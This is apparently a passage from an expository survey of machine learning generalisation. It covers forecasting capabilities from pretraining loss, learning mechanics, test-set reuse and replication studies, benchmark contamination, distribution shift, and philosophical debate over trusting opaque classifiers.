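Scoring does not explain every sudden improvement. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes by their pretraining loss. On several exams and sets of mathematics problems, the models performed near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The same pattern appeared under smoother measures. The models had all trained on the same data, so the threshold does not carry over to models that use different data or divide text into different tokens.

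Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, also found sudden changes in the loss itself. They tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens during five training runs. The loss on an individual token often rose or fell abruptly, and in similar ways in different runs. The average over many such tokens can still be smooth, as Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills suggests, so a particular ability could arrive suddenly even when the overall loss changes smoothly. However, a jump during one model's training does not imply a jump between a smaller model and a larger one.

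### Forecasting tasks from loss

Forecasts of the loss can be very accurate. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have failed. As those models grew, they had got worse at judging whether a past bet had been wise, but GPT-4 was almost perfect at it.

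Researchers now usually forecast a larger model's test accuracy in two steps. They first predict how much probability the model will give to the correct answers, then convert that into accuracy with a curve fitted to existing models. Meta used this method to predict its largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of science questions, using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, and the prediction was only slightly too low. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used about 1% of the target models' computation to train small models, and predicted accuracy on four multiple-choice tests to within 2 percentage points. Their errors were larger on other tests.

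The overall success rate may be much lower. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reviewed published results on many tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment could reverse the trend. Performance on multiple-choice tests is especially hard to predict, because accuracy depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

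When small models lack an ability completely, their results show no trend to extrapolate. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tuned small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. By measuring how that size changed as they used more fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict an ability that would appear only with four times as much pretraining computation as their models had used. A fourfold increase is small compared with the growth between generations of models.

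Training after pretraining weakens the link further. The table shows scores that 机器之心 reported from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

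From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can teach it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on capability but not an upper one. METR found that the index did not accelerate nearly as much as the loss did in 2026.

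OpenAI still considers loss the best single guide to new abilities, but concedes that nobody could predict which ones would appear at which loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in the same month that OpenAI published these figures. No scaling law had forecast either event. The lower loss may not have been the cause, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time, as thezvi points out.

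OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the rate METR measured, the loss would fall to 0.70 within about three months.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues treat scaling laws as an early part of a theory they call *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branch of physics that describes how objects move under forces. In training, the parameters move and the gradients act as the forces. The theory would predict averages, such as a network's loss or the overall structure of its features, rather than follow each weight. It would also give up guarantees that hold for every possible data set in exchange for accurate predictions on typical ones. That seems a sensible trade, given how loose the worst-case bounds are.

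They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

Researchers can solve some simplified models completely. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear units, learns the patterns in the data one after another, strongest first. Kernel methods are another solvable case.

The second is that networks often become simpler as their size goes to infinity, just as the gas laws emerge from vast numbers of molecules. The infinite-width limit can be lazy or allow feature learning, depending on how it is taken. The infinite-depth limit also varies. A transformer reaches a different kind of solution if each layer's contribution shrinks as $1/\text{depth}$ than if it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$, and it is not yet clear which of these two depth limits matters more.

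The third line of research looks for simple empirical laws. Scaling laws are the best known, and another is the "edge of stability". Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on the whole data set at once with step size $\eta$, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and stay there. With a step size of 0.01, that is 200. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, so on a simple bowl-shaped loss the steps would overshoot by more and more if $h$ were above $2/\eta$. The networks' training does not diverge in this way.

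Fourth, researchers can now separate the effects of some training settings from those of other factors. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) found how to scale weights and learning rates with width so that the best settings for a small model also suit a large one. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model, applied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the training run.

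Different architectures, trained on different tasks, often develop similar internal representations and similar biases toward certain solutions. A theory might therefore not need to treat every network separately.

Some people doubt that a fundamental theory is possible or worth having, often because they see neural networks as black boxes. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers can record every weight, gradient and activation during training, and can repeat any experiment. They say networks are hard to understand because they are complex. They agree that a theory of hundreds of billions of individual parameters is hopeless, but the gas laws work without a theory of every molecule, which would also be hopeless.

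This reply is only partly convincing. A physicist can ignore the individual histories of gas molecules because the molecules are nearly all alike. A language model's parameters encode facts about many different subjects, so averages over them may not show what the model can do. Learning mechanics could predict loss and still not explain how particular abilities arise.

Other sceptics doubt that theory is useful, since engineers have improved models mostly by trial and error. Simon and colleagues accept that theory plays little part in daily practice. They reply that steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics, and that both theories later improved the machines. They can also point to scaling laws, which already guide how developers divide their computing budgets, and to the transfer of settings from small models to large ones. Both have saved a lot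 of money, though the scaling laws came from fitting curves, not from theory.

A third doubt is that the solvable models are too unrealistic. Simon and colleagues concede that theories based on lazy networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs. They also acknowledge that although researchers have solved some models that do learn features, each covers one mechanism under its own assumptions about the data, and no framework unites them.

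Proponents of learning mechanics want a theory that makes numerical predictions and derives them from first principles. Scaling laws do not yet meet that standard. The Chinchilla law makes numerical predictions, but someone has to train hundreds of models to find its constants. Predicting scaling laws is one of the ten open directions that the proponents list.

Scaling laws are hard to explain in large part because researchers have no simple mathematical description of the whole distribution of text or photographs. Each theory of the exponents replaces this distribution with something easier to handle, such as a dimension, a list of eigenvalues or a ranking of skills. Cagnetta and colleagues' success suggests that two well-chosen statistics may sometimes be enough to predict the loss, but nobody has found statistics that predict when a model will learn to write a proof.

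A theory would also need a good measure of how complex a learned function is. For linearised networks, the kernel's eigenvalues provide one, and they help explain why such networks tend to learn simple functions from realistic data. When a network's features change during training, that measure changes too, and researchers do not agree on how to define feature learning. Neither weight norms nor Kolmogorov complexity has provided a good measure for these networks.

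## New test sets and new conditions

Even without a theory of why networks generalise, a test set can show that a particular network does. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this only if the test examples played no part in choosing the model and come from the same distribution as the examples the network will be used on. Researchers often break the first condition by comparing many models on one test set, and the second rarely holds exactly outside the laboratory. Experiments since 2019 suggest that reusing a large test set usually does little harm, but that a slight change in the data can lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

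### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original recipes. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers picked ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the selection frequencies of the original test images.

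They then tested classifiers from a decade of research. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Data set and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
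| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The new accuracies lay close to a straight line:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} &= 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7\\
\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} &= 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2
\end{aligned}$$

Let $T$ be the original test set, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $T'$ the new one, drawn from $\mathcal{D}'$. The increase in a model's error then has three parts:

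$$L_{T'} - L_T = \underbrace{[L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_T]}_{\text{reuse of the old test set}} + \underbrace{[L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{\mathcal{D}}]}_{\text{change of distribution}} + \underbrace{[L_{T'} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}]}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the last part, because nobody had used the new images to choose a model. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about 1.4 percentage points.

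Later models, which developers had tuned for longer on the same test images, gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the original test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet ones. If reuse of the test set were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, later models should have gained less on the new images. This is strong evidence against the usual form of overfitting, although Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. The most likely explanation for the drop is a change of distribution.

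### Slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. Their first new set had an average selection frequency of 73%, and the models' average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than the original on the set with an average selection frequency of 85%, and 2.1 points higher on the set with 93%. So choosing different correctly labelled photographs from the same source can change accuracy by about 14 points.

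A simple model shows how harder images could produce a regular pattern. Suppose that each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

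Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a classifier's accuracy gives a number that rises linearly with its skill, and a higher average difficulty lowers this number by the same amount for every classifier. Subtracting 1/3 from it reproduces the ImageNet results well, predicting new accuracies of 73.1% for the best network, 67.3% for ResNet-152 and 43.3% for AlexNet, all within a percentage point of the measured ones. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it doesn't explain what makes an image difficult. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the networks were not noticeably harder for people.

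*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to the way selection frequencies were matched. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already discarded unclear photographs, but the new pool from Flickr still contained many. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet photograph with the same measurement. In one version of the paper's mathematical model, with ten workers per image, about 29% of the new test set has the same mix of clear and unclear images as the unfiltered pool.

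When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image, they got 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained. The bias largely explains why the new images were harder, but not why networks are so sensitive to a modest change in difficulty.

Wrong and incomplete labels complicate the comparison. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that images with several valid labels help explain the drop on the new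 test set. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are also wrong. But label errors could explain the drop only if they were more common in the new set, which this estimate doesn't show.

The drop persists in later tests. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 79% on the original images and 72% on the new ones. On a subset of new images that other models usually got wrong, mislabeled images accounted for 49% of the 36 models' errors.

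### Why reusing a test set did so little harm

In the worst case, repeated use can quickly make a test set's scores misleading. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples from two equally common classes. A researcher submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and predicts each label by majority vote. After the reversals, each set agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined classifier scores about 60% on the test set, but its accuracy on new examples is still 50%.

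In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compare this case with one in which all the models are fixed before testing. With $k$ models and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error in measured accuracy grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ when models are chosen adaptively, but only as $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ when they are fixed in advance. Ignoring constants, 1,000 models and 10,000 examples give errors of 32 and 2.6 percentage points respectively.

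Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a good test of how reusing a test set affects scores in practice. It splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the competition, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. When the split is random, both parts have the same distribution, so a systematic difference between the scores must come from reuse of the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

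They found little overfitting, even in a competition with about 35,000 submissions. The effect was typically less than one percentage point among the highest-scoring entries. Most of the large differences occurred where the test set was tiny or the split was not random. One public test set had 90 examples, and another competition used brain recordings from only seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) argues that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard, but its examples are the competitions with the largest differences, so it doesn't contradict the finding about typical ones.

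One reason for the small effect is that the models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues examined 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Similar models tend to be lucky on the same test images, so trying many of them gives fewer chances of a misleadingly high score. Mania and colleagues calculated that, even ignoring this similarity, 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Allowing for similarity roughly quadruples the number of models. Both calculations assume that nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models, so they explain only part of the result.

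Researchers may also learn little from each test because they mostly act on results that beat the previous best. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that works this way, updating the best score only when a submission clearly improves on it. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition through it and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

These results do not make it safe to tune on the test set, which is common practice according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). Automated searches can fit chance patterns in the test set more efficiently than people do. In one comparison, such a search showed significant overfitting on 41 of 48 classification tasks.

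Small test sets also limit how precisely scores measure performance. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 ARC Prize, a competition with abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points at 95% confidence for one system chosen before testing, and 25 points for 10,000 such systems at once. Even the wider margin is not guaranteed if developers used earlier scores to improve their systems.

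### Language models that have seen the questions

A language model's training data may include the test questions, since many benchmarks are on the public internet. If it does, the model's parameters depend on the test questions, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees nothing about its accuracy on new ones.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured contamination by comparing models' accuracy on original and reworded questions. A model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On average, this training raised accuracy on the original questions by about 19 percentage points more than on the reworded ones.

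The two rankings of 47 public models on four benchmarks had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When Xiao and Cheng added the deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, one of them fell 17 places on the reworded questions. So contamination can distort a ranking, but it had little effect on the ranking of these public models, which date from 2024 or earlier.

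This test can fail to detect a model trained on reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng therefore also used newly written questions, which exposed such models and gave a slightly lower correlation of 0.972 for public models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a decontaminated version of the MMLU exams lowered scores and did change the ranking. The results may differ partly because rebuilding a benchmark can change what its questions test or how hard they are.

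Benchmarks can also stop being useful because their answers are wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended against using it, citing growing contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so faulty tests caused some of the remaining failures. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

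### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Models with similar scores on a test set that nobody has reused can still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with similar test scores but different behaviour under new conditions.

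"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, differing only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the test images were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

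D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training, and measured each version's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The ten AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 standard test images. The smaller sample did not easily explain the difference ($p = 0.007$).

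Two of these models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. In a similar experiment with ten skin-condition classifiers, accuracy on one group of skin types also varied between classifiers more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.03$), though D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each model's accuracy on patients and cameras like those in the test set, but not to its accuracy on the new camera, whose images come from a different distribution. A larger test set from the old cameras would give a more precise estimate of each model's accuracy on those cameras, but it wouldn't show which model is most accurate on the new one.

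### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in other settings. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a clear case in networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from another. The networks could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

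The test-set guarantee holds for such a classifier as long as new X-rays come from the same two systems in the same proportions. At a third hospital, or within only one of the two systems, the distribution is different and the shortcut no longer helps.

A shortcut can be the best strategy for the test data, which distinguishes this problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink could have scored lower on the test set. But the classifier is meant to help before a doctor has made that judgement, so choosing the model with the highest test accuracy would favour the wrong one.

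### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to average accuracy on randomly drawn inputs, but it doesn't apply to adversarial examples, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that the model gets wrong instead of drawing inputs at random.

Many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of the same size. Changing every value slightly in the most harmful direction moves the score about 390 times as far as changes of the same size in random directions typically do. This is why a model can withstand random noise but fail under a chosen change that is no larger.

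According to Grote and colleagues, the most common interpretation is that networks use features that predict the label but that people can't perceive. Training against such attacks does not necessarily help with ordinary changes in the data. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, and its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what the straight line predicted for an ordinary network.

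### Predicting accuracy under new conditions

Classical theory limits the difference in accuracy between an old distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a new one $\mathcal{D}'$ by a measure of the distance between them:

$$|\text{accuracy on } \mathcal{D} - \text{accuracy on } \mathcal{D}'| \le d(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}').$$

One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If two kinds of camera produce images that are easy to tell apart, this distance is close to 1 and the bound is nearly vacuous, even if a classifier works equally well on both.

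Experiments have found a much more regular relation. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy under old and new conditions for a wide range of models, after applying the same $\Phi^{-1}$ transformation as in the difficulty model. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the new accuracies that a straight line explains.

| Change in the data | Models | $R^2$ |
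|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to Recht and colleagues' test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the regularisation moved a model along the line but not away from it. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models to a different line, as it did for the wildlife photographs.

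These results are compatible with the experiments on random seeds, because a line fitted to models with very different test scores can predict their accuracies well but still gives the same prediction for models with the same test score. The relation also depends on the kind of change. For CIFAR-10, it held well when Miller and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, but was much weaker when they added random noise to each pixel.

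Finding the line normally requires labelled examples from the new conditions. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Christina Baek and colleagues reported that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. When agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy usually doesn't either, which is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. But this is an observed pattern, and Grote and colleagues note that methods for predicting distribution shifts have proofs only under stylised conditions.

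The most worrying exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments was tumour detection. They trained models on tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital that used different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals had between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accuracy on images from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The new hospital would have to label some of its own images and test the models on them to choose between them.

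## Whether conclusions from such models are justified

Whether a conclusion drawn from a deep network is justified depends on what evidence we have besides the network's output. A hospital, for example, can measure a classifier's accuracy on its own patients without knowing why the classifier works. Some philosophers doubt that this is enough to justify relying on the classifier. They argue that we may trust a method only if we can say why it works, and that nobody can say why deep networks generalise. The claim about networks is largely true, but the claim about trust is too strong for some conclusions and about right for others.

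### What a test on 10,000 patients establishes

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic classifier on 10,000 patients whose records were not used to build it. Specialists have independently established that 1,000 of them have the disease.

| Classifier's result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 450 |
| Negative | 100 | 8,550 |

The classifier labels 94.5% of the patients correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy in the population they came from is between 93.1% and 95.9%, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the patients are a random sample and that the specialists are right, but it doesn't depend on how the network works. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore no reason to reject the conclusion. Similarly, doctors had prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

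Strictly, the guarantee applies to the testing procedure rather than to a particular result. Before the hospital draws its sample, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured accuracy will fall within 1.4 points of the true one. Once the result is in, the measured accuracy either is or is not that close, so 95% is not the probability that this particular result is close. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2025) mentions two ways to draw a conclusion from the result anyway. We can follow Ronald Fisher and reason that either the measurement is close or something improbable has happened, and dismiss the second possibility. Or we can follow Jerzy Neyman and adopt a policy of acting on such measurements, knowing that it will mislead us in at most 5% of tests.

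Neither route leads to a conclusion about one patient. Of the 1,350 positive results, 900, or two-thirds, are correct. But a patient belongs to many groups, and that fraction may be higher or lower in each. If only 20 of the positive results came from patients under 30, the margin of error for that group would be 30 percentage points.

Suppose the classifier is used at a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease instead of 10%, and it still detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Among 10,000 patients, it detects 90 of the 100 who are sick and flags 495 who are not. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 95%, but only 15% of its positive results are correct. The detection rates could easily change too, because the classifier may rely on a shortcut that fails at the new hospital, and test scores from the old one would not show this.

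### Trusting a reliable process

Computational reliabilism is the best-known defence of trusting outputs that nobody can fully explain. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed it for computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than a person could check. The view draws on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applied it to medicine, arguing that reliability gives doctors a reason to trust an algorithm even if it isn't transparent.

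Grote and colleagues list the four kinds of evidence that the theory accepts. For the diagnostic classifier, they would be:

- **Verification and validation:** formal checks and tests such as the one on 10,000 patients.
- **Robustness analysis:** further tests with other scanners or age groups.
- **A history of use:** a record of diagnoses that later proved right or wrong.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of specialists that the classifier deserves their trust.

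This resembles how medicine already judges drugs and laboratory tests. Grote and colleagues object that the last two kinds of evidence depend on doctors already knowing how to use such outputs. Introducing a classifier can disrupt this, for example if doctors look less carefully at patients it has cleared. An accurate classifier doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and Grote and colleagues say the ideal way to find out whether one does is a randomised trial of doctors working with and without it.

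*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) gives a more basic reason for doubt. We trust a scientific instrument because someone can assess how it reaches a reading, and we have ways of assessing human experts too. Duede argues that a network's opacity rules out both kinds of assessment and leaves only its track record, so we need a new concept of reliability. Grote and colleagues point out that Duede doesn't say what that concept would be.

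A track record is enough to justify conclusions about average accuracy at the first hospital. Justifying them at the second hospital is harder because the record comes from somewhere else. Calling a process reliable has no definite meaning until we say which cases it is reliable for, and computational reliabilism alone does not establish how far a good record extends.

### Being right in nearby situations

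Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a trustworthy classifier must enable its users to know that its outputs are correct, which takes more than reliability. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right but doesn't know the time. On one popular account, knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong in forming the same belief. A belief based on the stopped clock isn't safe, because a minute later the clock would have shown the same time and been wrong.

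Vandenburgh's main example is a network that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The negative images came from one collection and the positive ones from another, and the network partly relied on differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid images, and the network did worse. Its correct answers were therefore partly luck, even on data where it was nearly always right. A useless model can also look reliable when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model that never detects it is right 98% of the time.

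Safety can vary between hospitals that use the same classifier. Suppose the classifier flags every patient with Covid and every patient with SARS, a related disease. If a hospital sees one SARS patient for every 1,000 with Covid, about 0.1% of these positive results are wrong. If it sees 200, about 17% are wrong. Vandenburgh argues that at the second hospital even a correct positive result is not knowledge, because the patient could easily have had SARS.

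A model can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe if that feature never changes the answer. It also doesn't have to withstand every deliberate attack. Similarly, people learn from testimony where lies are rare, even though they can't always detect a skilled liar.

The main difficulty is deciding which situations are nearby. Vandenburgh shows that the distance between images can't be the measure. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes most of the pixels but is a small change in the world. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's scan with a copy of a sick patient's, the image is identical to the sick patient's but the situation is far-fetched. Buijsman (2023) faces a similar problem in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* Many AI systems are reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but not over all possible ones. Buijsman argues that reliability should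 be measured over the local range, which must be large enough that a correct output is not an accident.

Whether a model meets the requirement depends largely on the range chosen. If the range includes every tiny change to the pixels, adversarial examples would disqualify most image classifiers. If it includes only the patients a hospital is likely to see, the requirement is nearly the same as requiring a test on that hospital's patients. Knowledge also seems too high a standard for some decisions. A doctor can reasonably order a biopsy after a positive result if such results are right two-thirds of the time. Vandenburgh's standard is more plausible for deciding when to stop investigating, because a doctor needs more than favourable odds to start a dangerous treatment.

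### Learning about the disease

Doctors might also hope to learn something about the disease from the classifier. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows why a transparent model may explain little. Two kinds of coin sit on a board. A coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and this continues until no more coins need to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule would allow mixed neighbourhoods. So mild preferences could segregate a city, but the model alone doesn't establish that they have ever done so. Researchers gathered evidence about people's real preferences only years later, and it gave limited support.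 Still, people can learn from the model without knowing how it was implemented, or whether a computer was used at all.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart (2022) reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that we need to understand a network better than we do now before we can use it to explain a phenomenon. The Covid detector supports their argument. The excellent evidence that Covid affects the lungs is irrelevant to a prediction based on the space above the shoulders. We can't tell which medical evidence bears on a prediction until we know roughly what the network relied on.

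Experiments with altered images may be enough for this. It doesn't require reading the whole rule from the weights, as researchers have done for modular addition. Software that highlights the parts of an image that led to a prediction can suggest experiments, but Grote and colleagues warn that such tools can be wrong and often give conflicting results, so their output is weak evidence on its own.

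### What learning theory can say about simplicity

A test set can support trust in a finished classifier, but it does not explain why the method that produced it was sensible. Learning theory addresses that question. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (the earlier of two papers with that title), Sterkenburg (2024) argues that the justification the theory provides is always relative to a hypothesis class, which the designer must choose using prior knowledge of the problem.

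The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every justification needs such a starting point. Sterkenburg does not see this as a reason for scepticism, because enquiry always starts from beliefs that nobody currently doubts, and the useful question is how to improve on them.

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that no theorem can support it in general, because for every subject where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is a possible one where it is less accurate. Sterkenburg accepts this but defends a more limited version, in which we should prefer simpler classes of functions because they have better guarantees. A class is simple in this sense if it has low capacity, regardless of how simple each function in it is.

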